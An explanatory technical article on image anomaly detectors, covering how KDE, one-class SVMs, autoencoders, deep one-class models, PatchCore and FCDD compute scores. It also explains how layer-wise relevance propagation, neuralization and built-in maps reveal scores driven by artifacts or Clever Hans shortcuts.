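# Explaining anomaly detectors and finding scores driven by image artifacts

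## What does an anomaly detector compute, and when is its score right for the wrong reason?

Anomaly detection means finding observations that deviate considerably from some notion of normal, such as a cracked part on a production line, a lesion in a brain scan or a fraudulent card payment. The usual approach is one-class learning, in which a detector trains only on normal examples. The detector then computes an anomaly score for each new input, which is higher the less the input resembles the training data. To explain a score, researchers try to find which parts of an image it comes from. Sometimes it comes from an artifact, a feature caused by how the image was taken, stored or processed and unrelated to the condition of the object in it.

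Defects are left out of training for practical reasons. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that the few available rarely cover all the ways something can be abnormal. A bottling plant, for example, has many good bottles but few broken ones, and a new fault may look different from all of them.

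Glass bottles are a standard test case. *Few-Shot Defect Segmentation Leveraging Abundant Normal Training Samples Through Normal Background Regularization* (2020) lists 209 pictures of good bottles for training, and 20 of good bottles and 63 of defective ones for testing. The detector fits a model to the 209 training pictures and scores each new bottle. An engineer picks a threshold, and the production line rejects every bottle whose score reaches it. The result can be a false alarm, which throws away a good bottle, or a miss, which lets a defective one through. With only pictures of good bottles, the engineer can control only the false-alarm rate, for instance by choosing a threshold that 5% of good bottles reach. A boundary wide enough to enclose every good bottle would prevent all false alarms, but it would also enclose most defective bottles. The difficulty is drawing a tight boundary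 without having seen any defective bottles.

Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as the points x where p⁺(x), the probability density of normal data, falls below some level, and −log p⁺(x) would be a perfect score. Nobody knows this density for pictures of bottles. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and 209 examples are too few to estimate the density well. Practical detectors therefore use some kind of distance instead, and they differ mainly in what they measure the distance to.

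### Five ways to compute a score

Kernel density estimation (KDE) keeps all n training images x₁ … xₙ and places a smooth bump of density on each. With Gaussian bumps the score is

s(x) = −log [ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²) ]

where ‖x − xⱼ‖² is the squared difference between the two images, summed over all pixels, and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. The exponential shrinks quickly with distance, so when γ is large the nearest training images dominate the sum. The formula then amounts to soft min-pooling, a smooth version of taking the smallest of several distances. With γ = 1 and three training images at squared distances 4, 9 and 25, the soft minimum is 3.99 (leaving aside a constant that depends only on n).

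The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) keeps only some of the training examples, its support vectors uⱼ, and gives each a weight αⱼ. It computes g(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ k(‖x − uⱼ‖), where the kernel k is a similarity that falls with distance. g(x) is large for typical inputs and small for anomalous ones, which is the reverse of an anomaly score. It also flattens towards zero far from the data, where an anomaly score should keep growing. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) solves both problems for Gaussian and similar kernels by using s(x) = −log g(x).

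An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Writing r(x) for the rebuilt version, the score is

s(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖²

The difference x − r(x) is the residual. The method assumes that a network trained only on good bottles will be unable to rebuild a crack. Training does not guarantee this, because it only reduces the error on normal images.

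A deep one-class model also uses a network, φ, but never returns to pixels. It maps each image to a list of learned features and measures how far that list lies from a fixed centre c:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

Training pulls the normal images towards c. A network could do this perfectly but uselessly by mapping every input to c, so designers restrict the architecture or start from features that a network has already learned elsewhere. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, started from the features of VGG-16, a network for recognising objects in everyday photographs. They removed its classification layer and measured distances using the 4,096 features that remained.

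PatchCore compares patches, where the other methods compare whole images. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, pass each normal image through a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They take the features from its middle layers, one list of numbers for each small region, and store them in a memory bank. For a typical product category the full bank holds some 200,000 entries, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026). PatchCore thins it to a subset chosen so that no discarded patch lies far from a retained one. For a new image, it finds the distance from every patch to its nearest stored patch uⱼ and then takes the largest of these distances:

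s(x) = maxₖ minⱼ ‖φₖ(x) − uⱼ‖

Here φₖ(x) stands for the features of patch k. The original method also rescales the result according to how isolated the matching stored patch is. The same patch distances, arranged by position and enlarged to the size of the image, form an anomaly map with a score for each location. Taking the maximum suits small local defects because one bad patch makes a part bad, but it also means that one odd patch at the image border can set the score for the whole part. PatchCore is old for this field, but researchers still use it as a baseline, and *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) restates its formula almost unchanged.

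Although these methods come from different traditions, Kauffmann and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on the Clever Hans effect, fit KDE, the autoencoder and the deep one-class model into a single scheme: extract features (if any), measure the distance to one or more templates, and pool the distances. None of the five formulas has a term for defects, so background, edges and noise count toward the distance in the same way as cracks, unless the features happen to suppress them.

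### The benchmark and its yardsticks

Most of the evidence on industrial images comes from MVTec AD, a dataset released in 2019. It covers 15 product categories: ten objects, such as bottles, screws and zippers, and five textures, such as wood and carpet. *A Survey on Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Industrial Images* (2022) counts 3,629 defect-free images for training and validation and 1,725 images for testing, of which 1,258 show defects of 73 types. Each defective image comes with a mask that marks the defective pixels, so a researcher can check whether a high score came from the defect.

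Image-level AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomalous image scores higher than a random normal one. Suppose four good bottles score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and three defective ones score 4, 6 and 7. The defective bottle scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs of one defective and one good bottle, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%. Random guessing gives 50%. Pixel-level AUROC is the same measure applied to pixels, with scores from an anomaly map and labels from the masks.

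AUROC is computed without a threshold, but a factory needs one to decide which bottles to reject. With the threshold at 4.5, the line rejects the bottles that score 5, 6 and 7. The false negative rate, the share of defective bottles that the detector misses, is one in three. Precision, the share of rejected bottles that are defective, is two in three, and so is recall, the share of defective bottles that the line rejects. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is therefore 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches every defective bottle and raises F1 to 0.86, but doesn't change the AUROC.

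Image-level AUROC on MVTec AD has been close to 100% for years. Roth and colleagues reported up to 99.6% for PatchCore in 2021, and *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025) cites 99.8% for a later model. Much simpler detectors give erratic results. In the comparison by Ruff and colleagues, KDE on raw pixels reached 94.7% on wood, the best of nine methods, but 33.3% on metal nuts, which means that defective nuts usually scored lower than good ones. KDE compares only pixel values, so it seems unlikely that it did well on wood by recognizing defects such as drilled holes. AUROC can't show whether it did, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on which parts of the image produced them.

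### The horse and the heatmap

Later studies showed that Clever Hans, a horse that consistently gave correct answers to arithmetic problems, was watching for unintended gestures by his trainer or other people nearby. In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect is a correct prediction that rests on features irrelevant to the task. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) describe it as being "right for the wrong reasons" in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. An anomaly detector shows this effect when it gives a defective part a high score because of something other than the defect, and the result still counts as a success in testing. In the 2020 paper by Kauffmann and colleagues, an autoencoder reached an AUROC of 95.0% on bottles, but its score for one bottle with a large contamination in the middle came mostly from fine details around the outer part of the glass.

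A high score on a defective part can arise in three ways, each with different risks. The score can depend on the defect itself, in which case removing the defect from the image would bring the score down to normal.

The score can also depend on something that happens to accompany the defect. If the plant photographed its rejects on a different day, under a warmer lamp, every reject would look unusual because of its colour cast, and the detector would seem to be finding cracks. When classifiers trained on labelled examples become Clever Hanses, it is typically because they learned coincidences of this kind during training. A one-class detector can't learn them this way because it trains without defective examples, but the coincidence can still be present in the test set and inflate the test result.

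The score can also come largely from something present in every image, good or bad, such as wood grain, the outline of the object or fine noise. A feature that all images share cannot tell them apart, but many of these scores are sums, so it still affects which images exceed the threshold. Suppose the grain contributes 90 points to the score of every plank and a drilled hole adds 10. A threshold of 95 separates the planks perfectly. If a different camera softens the grain so that it contributes only 80 points, the drilled plank scores 90 and passes inspection, although its hole is as visible as before.

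Telling these cases apart requires tracing the score back to the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does this in a single backward pass through the network. It starts with the score at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer down to the input. A pixel's relevance is the share of the anomaly score that LRP assigns to it, and the shares add up approximately to the score. The division is easy for an autoencoder because the squared residual is already a sum over pixels. A deep one-class model has many layers between pixels and score, so it needs the full procedure. KDE and the one-class SVM are not networks, so researchers first apply neuralization, which rewrites the trained model as an equivalent network without retraining it.

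Unlike LRP, the more familiar gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Kauffmann and colleagues argue in *Towards Explaining Anomalies* that the gradient of a distance does not explain the size of the score, because it is no larger for a very abnormal input than for a mildly abnormal one.

Accounting for the size of the score also has a drawback. For the drilled plank under the old camera, a faithful explanation assigns 90% of the relevance to the grain. This accounts for the score correctly and exposes a real dependence that could cause misses if the camera changes. But the good planks got the same 90 points from their grain, so the hole is what raised this plank's score above the threshold. A heatmap that highlights the grain therefore does not prove that the detector ignored the hole. Checking this requires comparing the explanation with those of good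 planks, or changing the grain while keeping the hole.

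## How can a one-class SVM or kernel density model be turned into a network that explains itself?

KDE and the one-class SVM each compute a single sum over training examples, so they have no layers for LRP to propagate through. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann et al.) rewrites this sum as a small network that computes distances from the input to these examples and then takes their soft minimum. The explanation uses only the examples and weights the detector already stores.

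### A maximum for normal inputs, a minimum for anomalies

Suppose a detector stores pictures of airplanes as templates. A new picture is normal if it resembles any of them, so the detector can measure its similarity to each template and take the maximum. Recognizing anomalies by resemblance would require a template for every possible picture without an airplane, and there are exponentially many of those. The detector instead has to check that a picture matches none of the airplane templates, which it can do by measuring the distance to each one and taking the minimum. If the minimum is large, the picture is far from every template.

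The SVM output g(x) is a weighted sum of similarities between the input and the support vectors, and it behaves like a soft maximum because the largest terms dominate. Each term is the contribution of one support vector, so a normal input can be explained by listing the training examples it most resembles. Kauffmann and colleagues don't trace normality back to pixels. An input identical to a support vector lies at the peak of the kernel, where similarity falls off equally in every direction, so there is no basis for crediting one pixel more than another.

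Such a list is less useful for an anomaly. When an input lies far from all the data, its distances to the support vectors are all similar, and an engineer wants to know which features make it different from them.

g(x) would also leave almost nothing to distribute among the pixels of a very abnormal input, because it flattens towards zero. With the kernel exp(−‖x − uⱼ‖²) and a single training point, an input at squared distance 10 has a similarity of about 0.00005, and one at squared distance 20 has a similarity of about 0.000000002. Taking the negative logarithm recovers the squared distances, 10 and 20.

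Kauffmann and colleagues set two conditions for a measure of outlierness o(x), that is, for an anomaly score whose size is worth explaining:

- It never falls below zero.
- Far from the data, it grows like a power of the distance. As t increases, o(tx) / ‖tx‖^q approaches a constant c > 0, for some q ≥ 1.

The score has to grow with ordinary Euclidean distance, which excludes some familiar scores, such as the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is estimated from the data. The Gaussian score measures distance relative to the fitted covariance instead. If good bottles vary a lot in brightness and hardly at all in width, a tiny error in width raises this score more than a large error in brightness.

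The transformation of g(x) that meets the conditions depends on how fast the kernel falls. For exponential kernels, such as the Gaussian, it is −log g(x). The t-Student kernel, 1/(a + ‖x − uⱼ‖^q), falls only as a power of the distance, so −log g(x) would grow too slowly. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore use m/g(x), where m is the number of support vectors. Both transformations reverse the ranking of the inputs, so the detector still rejects the same parts once the engineer has converted the threshold.

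### Rewriting the formula as a network

For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²), the network has a distance layer

hⱼ = γ‖x − uⱼ‖² − log αⱼ

and a pooling layer

o(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(−hⱼ)

Each exp(−hⱼ) equals αⱼ times the kernel, so the sum inside the logarithm is g(x) and the output is exactly −log g(x). Kauffmann and colleagues call hⱼ an effective distance because, at the same distance, a support vector with a large weight counts as closer than one with a small weight. KDE is the special case in which every training image has weight 1/n. For t-Student kernels, the effective distance is (a + ‖x − uⱼ‖^q)/αⱼ and the pooling layer computes the harmonic mean, which also depends mostly on the smallest values.

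This rewriting is the neuralization step. In *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025) contrast it with surrogate modelling, in which researchers train a second model to imitate the first and then explain that model, which may not imitate the first accurately.

### Tracing the score back to the features

The rules for the backward pass come from deep Taylor decomposition. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus one term per input, which is the slope for that input multiplied by the input's change from the reference point. If the function is zero at the reference point and the approximation is good, these terms add up to the function's value, and each can serve as the contribution of one input.

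A single Taylor expansion of the whole detector is awkward because it requires finding a nearby point with a score of zero. As the input changes, the nearest such point can jump from one group of training examples to another, so two almost identical images could receive quite different explanations. Deep Taylor decomposition instead performs a separate expansion at each layer, where a suitable reference point is easy to write down.

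In the pooling layer for exponential kernels, the reference point is the set of effective distances with the score o(x) subtracted from each. Lowering every distance by the same amount lowers the soft minimum by exactly that amount, so the output at the reference point is zero. The output also falls in a straight line on the way there, so the expansion has no remainder. Support vector j receives the relevance

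Rⱼ = pⱼ · o(x), with pⱼ = exp(−hⱼ) / Σₗ exp(−hₗ)

The shares pⱼ add up to one, and the nearest support vectors get most of the relevance, which Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) call a "min-take-most" redistribution. Each share also equals αⱼ k(‖x − uⱼ‖)/g(x), the fraction of the SVM's sum that comes from support vector uⱼ. The same expression holds for t-Student kernels.

The distance layer then divides each Rⱼ among the features in proportion to their squared differences, and the results for all support vectors add up:

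Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ − uⱼᵢ)² / ‖x − uⱼ‖² · Rⱼ

Kauffmann and colleagues derive this rule with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a line, here from the support vector towards the input. For a distance, the integral has an exact solution, so there is no need to approximate it in small steps.

Under these rules, the relevance of the features adds up to the score, a property called conservation, except for the part that comes from the term −log αⱼ in the effective distance. No pixel influences this term, and the 2018 rule leaves its contribution unassigned. A KDE model of the 209 good bottles gives each bottle the weight 1/209, so when one bottle dominates, the term contributes log 209, or about 5.3, to the score.

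Conservation is a useful but weak check, since dividing the score equally among all pixels would also satisfy it. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) treats conservation as a heuristic and instead derives several LRP rules for neural networks from an optimization principle.

### A worked example

A small example has two training points, (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the input (1, 3). With γ and both weights set to 1, the score is −log of the sum, over the training points, of exp(−squared distance to the input).

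| Training point | Squared distance | Share of the score | Part for feature 1 | Part for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 + 9 = 10 | 99.97% | 1/10 | 9/10 |
| (4, 0) | 9 + 9 = 18 | 0.03% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The score is −log(e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹⁸), just under 10. Feature 2 receives about 9 of it and feature 1 about 1. This fits the input's position, three units from the nearest training point in feature 2 and one unit in feature 1.

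A different kernel changes the explanation. With a t-Student kernel (a = 1, q = 2) and equal weights, the point (0, 0) gets only 63% of the relevance and (4, 0) gets 37%. Feature 2's share of the relevance that reaches the features falls from 90% to 75%. About 8% of the score reaches neither feature because it comes from the constant a.

When the method passes relevance from the support vectors to the features, it treats the shares pⱼ as constants, as an approximation, although they also depend on the input. This does little harm in the Gaussian example, because the point (0, 0) would keep 98% of the relevance even if feature 1 rose from 1 to 1.5. But at (2, 3) the two training points tie at 50% each, and raising feature 1 by 0.1 cuts the share of (0, 0) to 31%. The approximation is therefore good when one support vector dominates. The shares also do not change if all effective distances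 grow by the same amount.

The tie also shows why the gradient is a poor substitute for deep Taylor decomposition. At (2, 3) the score is 12.3, but its gradient with respect to feature 1 is zero, because moving towards one training point means moving away from the other. Sensitivity analysis uses the squared gradient as relevance, so it would assign feature 1 a relevance of zero, even though the input is two units away from both training points in that feature. Deep Taylor decomposition assigns it 3.8.

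### Tests on digits and photographs

Distances between whole images become less informative as the images get larger, so for photographs Kauffmann and colleagues train the SVM on small patches and add up the patch scores. They first trained it on 7 × 7 pixel patches from a single picture, so that the heatmap would mark whatever was unusual within that picture. In one test, they inserted a circle invisible to the human eye into a photograph of a regular grid. The heatmap showed the circle's edges, but a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, did not. The method also reacted to aliasing, the jagged patterns that can appear when software shrinks an image, so they smoothed the pictures during resizing to avoid it.

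These examples are only illustrations. For a test with a known answer, Kauffmann and colleagues joined two panels of 28 × 28 pixels, with a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection on the left and nothing on the right. A one-class SVM trained on one digit, such as zero, and then faced three kinds of image:

- A new zero beside an empty panel is normal and should produce no relevance.
- A zero beside some other digit should produce relevance on the right only.
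- A wrong digit on the left and any digit on the right should produce relevance on both sides.

They repeated this for all ten digits and compared the SVM with a Gaussian model that has a separate variance for each pixel. The Gaussian model's score is already a sum over pixels, so it needs no separate explanation method. Both models' explanations were good on the first two kinds of image, apart from a little relevance on normal ones. When both panels were wrong, the SVM assigned relevance to both, while the Gaussian model assigned little to the left one. In training, the left panel varied and the right one was always empty, so the Gaussian model divided deviations on the left by much larger variances.

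This evidence is encouraging but limited. The right answer is known only for each half of the image, so the test can't show whether the heatmap marks the right strokes. The Gaussian model is also a different detector, and its heatmap may well correctly explain its own lopsided score. Its failure is a reason to prefer the SVM as a detector, but only indirectly a reason to trust deep Taylor decomposition.

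A second experiment compared several explanations of the same detector. Kauffmann and colleagues cut each of the 50,000 small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into 625 overlapping patches of 147 numbers. They trained the SVM on 30,000 patches chosen at random from the total of more than 31 million. They then tested the explanations with pixel-flipping, which removes pixels from the most to the least relevant and records how quickly the score falls. A good explanation ranks the pixels that matter most first, so the score should drop early.

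The usual version of this test fails for anomalies because painting over a pixel can make an image even more unusual. Kauffmann and colleagues instead set the pixel's difference from every support vector to zero. Once they had done this for all pixels, no deviation remained and the input counted as normal.

They compared deep Taylor decomposition with five other ways of ordering the pixels: sensitivity analysis, the squared difference from the nearest support vector, the squared difference from a weighted average of the support vectors, the Sobel filter and a random order. They published the results as curves, without a table. Deep Taylor decomposition performed best for all the kernels in the main comparison. Sensitivity analysis missed pixels that contributed much of the score, and the difference from the average, the Sobel filter and the random order weren't competitive.

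With exponential kernels, the nearest-neighbour difference tended towards the same performance as the full method, because ignoring the other points changes almost nothing when the nearest one holds 99.97% of the relevance, as in the worked example. The soft version still has an advantage, because its heatmap changes gradually when a different support vector becomes the nearest, whereas the nearest-neighbour heatmap would jump.

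The test also favors the method. It removes the same differences that deep Taylor decomposition uses to rank the pixels, and if a single support vector dominates, this ranking is the best possible one by construction. The intermediate steps don't correspond to real images either, since a pixel can't match thousands of different support vectors at once. The result is good evidence that the heatmap reflects how the detector computes its score, but it doesn't show whether that score detects defects.

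### Where a faithful heatmap can mislead

The heatmap explains the score relative to the nearest training examples, so it can omit other features that would make the input normal if changed. Suppose the training points are (0, 0) and (5, 5) and the input is (5, 1). The nearest point is (5, 5), at squared distance 16, and it differs from the input only in feature 2, so feature 1 gets practically no relevance. Yet changing feature 1 alone from 5 to 0 would put the input right next to (0, 0) and lower the score from 16 to 1. An engineer who read the heatmap as a full list of what could be wrong with the part would miss feature 1.

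Because the differences are squared, the relevance scores don't show whether a pixel is too dark or too bright. A plain pixel heatmap also can't separate coarse shapes from fine noise at the same spot, though Kauffmann and colleagues later added a breakdown by spatial frequency.

High relevance also means only that something is rare in the training data. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a one-class SVM on messages without personal attacks, each represented by which words it contained. In an insulting message that began with an ironic "Fantastic!", this word received the most relevance, ahead of "idiot", because it is rare in neutral messages, which doesn't show that the detector understood the irony. Words missing from the message, such as "the" and "to", also received relevance, because a typical message contains them. In an image, relevance can likewise fall on an empty spot where a part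 is missing.

The total relevance to distribute depends partly on which transformation is chosen. The logarithm and the reciprocal, among others, preserve the ranking of the inputs but produce different totals. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may have more than one measure of outlierness, and they choose the simplest that meets their conditions.

### Autoencoders and deep one-class models

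Kauffmann and colleagues extended the procedure to detectors that are already neural networks in their 2020 paper on the Clever Hans effect. These detectors lacked a common way of handling the distance at the end. The three-layer scheme of features, distance and pooling provides one, and each detector uses the layers it needs.

| Detector | Features | What the distance is measured to | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
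| KDE | raw pixels | every training image | soft minimum |
| Autoencoder | raw pixels | the reconstruction | none |
| Deep one-class model | learned by a network | a fixed centre | none |

The same rules apply to KDE as to the SVM, except that the score has no constant term. The paper describes the approximation more precisely for KDE. As γ grows and the soft minimum approaches an ordinary minimum, the shares become locally constant and the correction that the method neglects goes to zero.

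For the autoencoder, the relevance of a pixel is its squared residual, because the method treats the reconstruction r(x) as a constant. The explanation therefore ignores how the network computed the reconstruction, which depends on the whole image. If a stain in the middle of a bottle caused the network to reconstruct the rim badly, the heatmap would mark the rim but would not show that the stain caused the error.

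The deep one-class model needs the longest backward pass. Kauffmann and colleagues place the centre at zero, so that each learned feature contributes its own square to the score. The standard LRP rule then passes relevance back through the network. If two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to a unit, the plain rule gives them 150% and −50% of its relevance. Such large shares of opposite sign can make an explanation unstable, so the rule has a setting that gives positive contributions extra weight. Doubling the positive contribution changes the shares to 120% and −20%, and a very large weight brings them close to 100% and 0%.

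At every layer, the method again treats a factor that depends on the input as constant. This is plausible because each activation influences the factor only through sums over many other activations, which dilutes its effect. But the argument is looser than the one for the SVM, where the shares can be computed and checked. A heatmap for a deep one-class model therefore deserves less confidence than one for KDE, even though both come from the same framework.

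The framework uses the same procedure to explain three quite different detectors, so differences between their heatmaps on the same industrial image are more likely to come from the detectors than from the explanation method. It also takes less computation than methods based on sampling, which have to run the detector many times.

### Clusters, classifiers and whole datasets

Neuralization also works for other models based on distances. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, applied it to k-means, which groups data by assigning each point to the nearest group centre. The method measures the evidence that a point x belongs to its group by subtracting the squared distance to its own centre from the squared distance to the nearest other centre. The squared terms in x cancel, leaving a linear function that increases in the direction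 from the other centre to the point's own. For kernel k-means, the distance to a group is minus the logarithm of a kernel sum, much like the anomaly score of KDE. A practical drawback is that each group needs its own network, as *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) notes in an application to stock-market data.

The 2018 tests examined the method as a whole, so they could not separate the benefit of neuralization from that of the propagation rules. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) separated the two for SVM and k-nearest-neighbour classifiers in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*. These models train on labelled examples, so they are not one-class detectors, but they rely on the same kinds of distance. The equivalent network reproduces the classifier's decision for every input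 but not its numerical output, so the match is looser than in the one-class case.

Bley and colleagues compared three ways to explain the SVM: multiplying the gradient by the input in the original model, doing the same in the neuralized version, and applying LRP rules to the neuralized version. In pixel-flipping tests on 11 datasets, neuralization alone improved the explanations on every dataset, and the LRP rules improved them further. The gains were largest for narrow kernels, where the original function flattens out near the training data and its gradient often points in an unhelpful direction. On BreastMNIST, a medical image dataset, neuralization with LRP lowered the error from 0.22 to 0.04 on a scale of −1 to 1.

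For SVMs, the method ranked first or second on eight of the 11 datasets, but on one about grains of rice even plain sensitivity analysis did better. For k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no useful gradient, it beat both alternatives on nine of 11 datasets. One alternative was SHAP, a popular method that removes features in many combinations and observes the effect. The approximation behind the method again treats shares as constant, and Bley and colleagues find it accurate when one pair of examples from opposite classes dominates. It is also accurate when neighbours of the same class lie close together and the classes lie far apart, because then it hardly matters which neighbour gets the credit.

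Naumann and colleagues extended the approach from single inputs to whole datasets. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two datasets are by the least total movement needed to match one's points to the other's. Finding the best matching takes an iterative search that is hard to express as a network, so the method runs the search first and then keeps the matching fixed. The remaining computation is a distance layer followed by a weighted pooling layer. The method passes relevance back through these layers from the total distance to pairs of points, and then to features.

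Freezing the matching is a bigger simplification than freezing the shares in an SVM, since removing a feature could change which points are matched. Naumann and colleagues tested the explanations by removing features and recomputing the Wasserstein distance. Their method scored highest or tied for highest in 29 of 30 combinations of datasets and distance settings, at the reported precision. Many margins were tiny, but they grew when the distance put more weight on outliers.

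They also applied the method to changes in how images were made, a problem that comes up with anomaly detectors. Using images of the same tissue patches under different stains, they compared the explanation with the actual change in each feature. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the explanation scored 0.99 to 1.00 for three image networks, while a simple comparison of the average features scored 0.77 to 0.96. The features were the outputs of those networks, so the explanation identified which learned features the stain had shifted, but not which pixels.

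## Is a map built into the detector more trustworthy than a heatmap computed afterwards?

LRP calculates its heatmap after the detector has computed its score, and for deep networks that calculation relies on approximations. A detector can avoid this extra calculation by scoring each region of the image first and then adding up the region scores. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the deep one-class model this way in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* and called it Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD).

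### How FCDD computes its map

A deep one-class model usually has fully connected layers near the end, where every output depends on the entire image, so its final features don't correspond to particular locations. FCDD has only convolutional and pooling layers, which apply the same small operation across the image, so each output depends on a limited area, called its receptive field. The outputs form a grid with the same layout as the image, so the lower left cell, for instance, depends on the lower left part of the image.

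If φ is the network's output for one cell, the cell's score is

A = √(φ² + 1) − 1

A cell's score is zero when φ is zero. It grows roughly like the square of φ when φ is small and almost linearly when φ is large, so one extreme cell dominates less than it would with squared distances. The anomaly score of the image is the sum of all cell scores. In a grid of four cells with outputs 0, 0, 0.5 and 3, the cell scores are 0, 0, 0.12 and 2.16. The image's score is 2.28, and the last cell accounts for 95% of it.

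Training works with the average cell score a, which is 0.57 in this example. The loss for one image is

a, if the image is normal
−log(1 − exp(−a)), if it is anomalous

The first line pushes every cell towards zero on normal images. The second is very large when the average a is close to zero, so it pushes a up on anomalous images. FCDD therefore needs some anomalous images and is not strictly one-class learning, but these images don't have to show real defects. For everyday photographs, Liznerski and colleagues used pictures from an unrelated collection. For MVTec AD, they inserted coloured blobs, which they call "confetti noise", into the training images.

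The grid is coarser than the image, so FCDD enlarges it by placing a Gaussian bump at the centre of each cell's receptive field, multiplying the bump by the cell's score and adding up all the bumps. It uses Gaussians because a pixel's influence on a cell tends to fall off in a roughly Gaussian way with distance from the centre. The width of the bumps, σ, doesn't affect the anomaly score, but it changes the heatmap considerably. On MVTec AD, increasing σ from 4 to 14 raised the pixel-level AUROC from 85.7% to 92.2%. Choosing σ well requires defect masks, which a factory may not have.

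### Localization on MVTec AD

Liznerski and colleagues compared FCDD with eight other detectors, including two autoencoders that differ in how they measure reconstruction error. They also trained a version of FCDD with one real defective image per defect type and its defect mask, which comes to three to eight images per product category. The table gives the average pixel-level AUROC and the values for five of the 15 categories.

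| Category | Autoencoder (AE-L2) | Autoencoder (AE-SS) | FCDD | FCDD with a few labelled defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 82% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Carpet | 59% | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| Tile | 51% | 59% | 91% | 98% |
| Bottle | 86% | 93% | 97% | 96% |
| Pill | 85% | 91% | 81% | 97% |
| Screw | 96% | 96% | 86% | 93% |

FCDD's average of 92% was the best result at the time for a detector without labelled defects, three points ahead of the next best. Its advantage came largely from textures such as carpet and tile, while both autoencoders did better on pills and screws. The detector that reached 96% was trained on an example of every type of defect in the test, and to match its map to the masks, so that figure gives little idea of how well FCDD would locate a new kind of fault.

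The evidence against gradient heatmaps is weaker. Liznerski and colleagues computed them for a similar detector that kept its fully connected layers, and judged by eye that they mostly showed blobs in the middle of the image. They didn't report any measurements of how well these heatmaps located anomalies. The built-in and gradient heatmaps also came from different networks, so the comparison can't show whether the gradient heatmaps were wrong or the detector really did respond to the middle of the image.

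Leaving out the fully connected layers lowered detection performance only slightly. In tests that treated one class of photographs as normal and the others as anomalous, FCDD reached an image-level AUROC of 95% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on ImageNet, compared with 96% and 97% for the detector with an unrestricted network.

### Horses with a watermark

FCDD's map also exposed a Clever Hans effect. Lapuschkin and colleagues had found that about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled everyday photographs, carry a watermark in the lower left corner. A classifier had learned to recognize horses by the watermark and failed without it. Liznerski and colleagues adapted this case by training FCDD with the horse pictures as anomalies and ImageNet as normal data. If the detector recognized horses, its map should highlight the horse rather than the watermark.

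On pictures with the watermark, the map was bright in the lower left corner and dark elsewhere, including on the horse. On other pictures it highlighted bars, grids and fences, because many of the horses are jumping over obstacles or standing in enclosures.

However, the horses were labelled as anomalies during training, so FCDD could learn, much as the classifier had, that a watermark separates them from ImageNet pictures. The experiment shows that a built-in map can reveal such a shortcut, but it doesn't show that a detector would learn one from normal images alone. The evidence also consists of example heatmaps, with no count of how often the watermark dominated and no measurement of the score after erasing it.

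### What the built-in map guarantees

FCDD's map shows exactly which cells produced a score, without relying on a propagation rule. Liznerski and colleagues also expect the map to be harder to manipulate than a post-hoc heatmap, because changing the map also changes the score, but they did not test this.

PatchCore's map comes with a weaker guarantee. The image score depends on the single most anomalous patch, so a second bright region in the map may have contributed nothing to the score. According to *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, PatchCore also smooths its enlarged map with a Gaussian of σ = 4. Smoothing lowers an isolated peak more than a broad plateau, so the brightest spot in the smoothed map may not be the patch that set the score.

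Even a map that sums exactly to the anomaly score can mislead someone who looks only at the bright spots. Suppose ten of a map's 784 cells lie on a defect and score 2 each, while the rest score 0.1 each. The pixel-level AUROC is 100%, but the background contributes about 77 of the total 97. This is the wood-grain problem again. With a built-in map, an engineer can at least find it by adding up the cells.

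The sum also breaks the score down only by cell, so it doesn't show which pixels inside a cell's receptive field caused that cell's score. If the field is 53 pixels wide, the cause of a high score can be 26 pixels from where the map places it. When Liznerski and colleagues widened the field on MVTec AD from 53 pixels to 243, which covered the whole image, the pixel-level AUROC fell from 88% to 75%. On CIFAR-10, widening the field to the whole image lowered the image-level AUROC by only about one point. A detector can apparently get much worse at locating anomalies while still detecting them almost as well.

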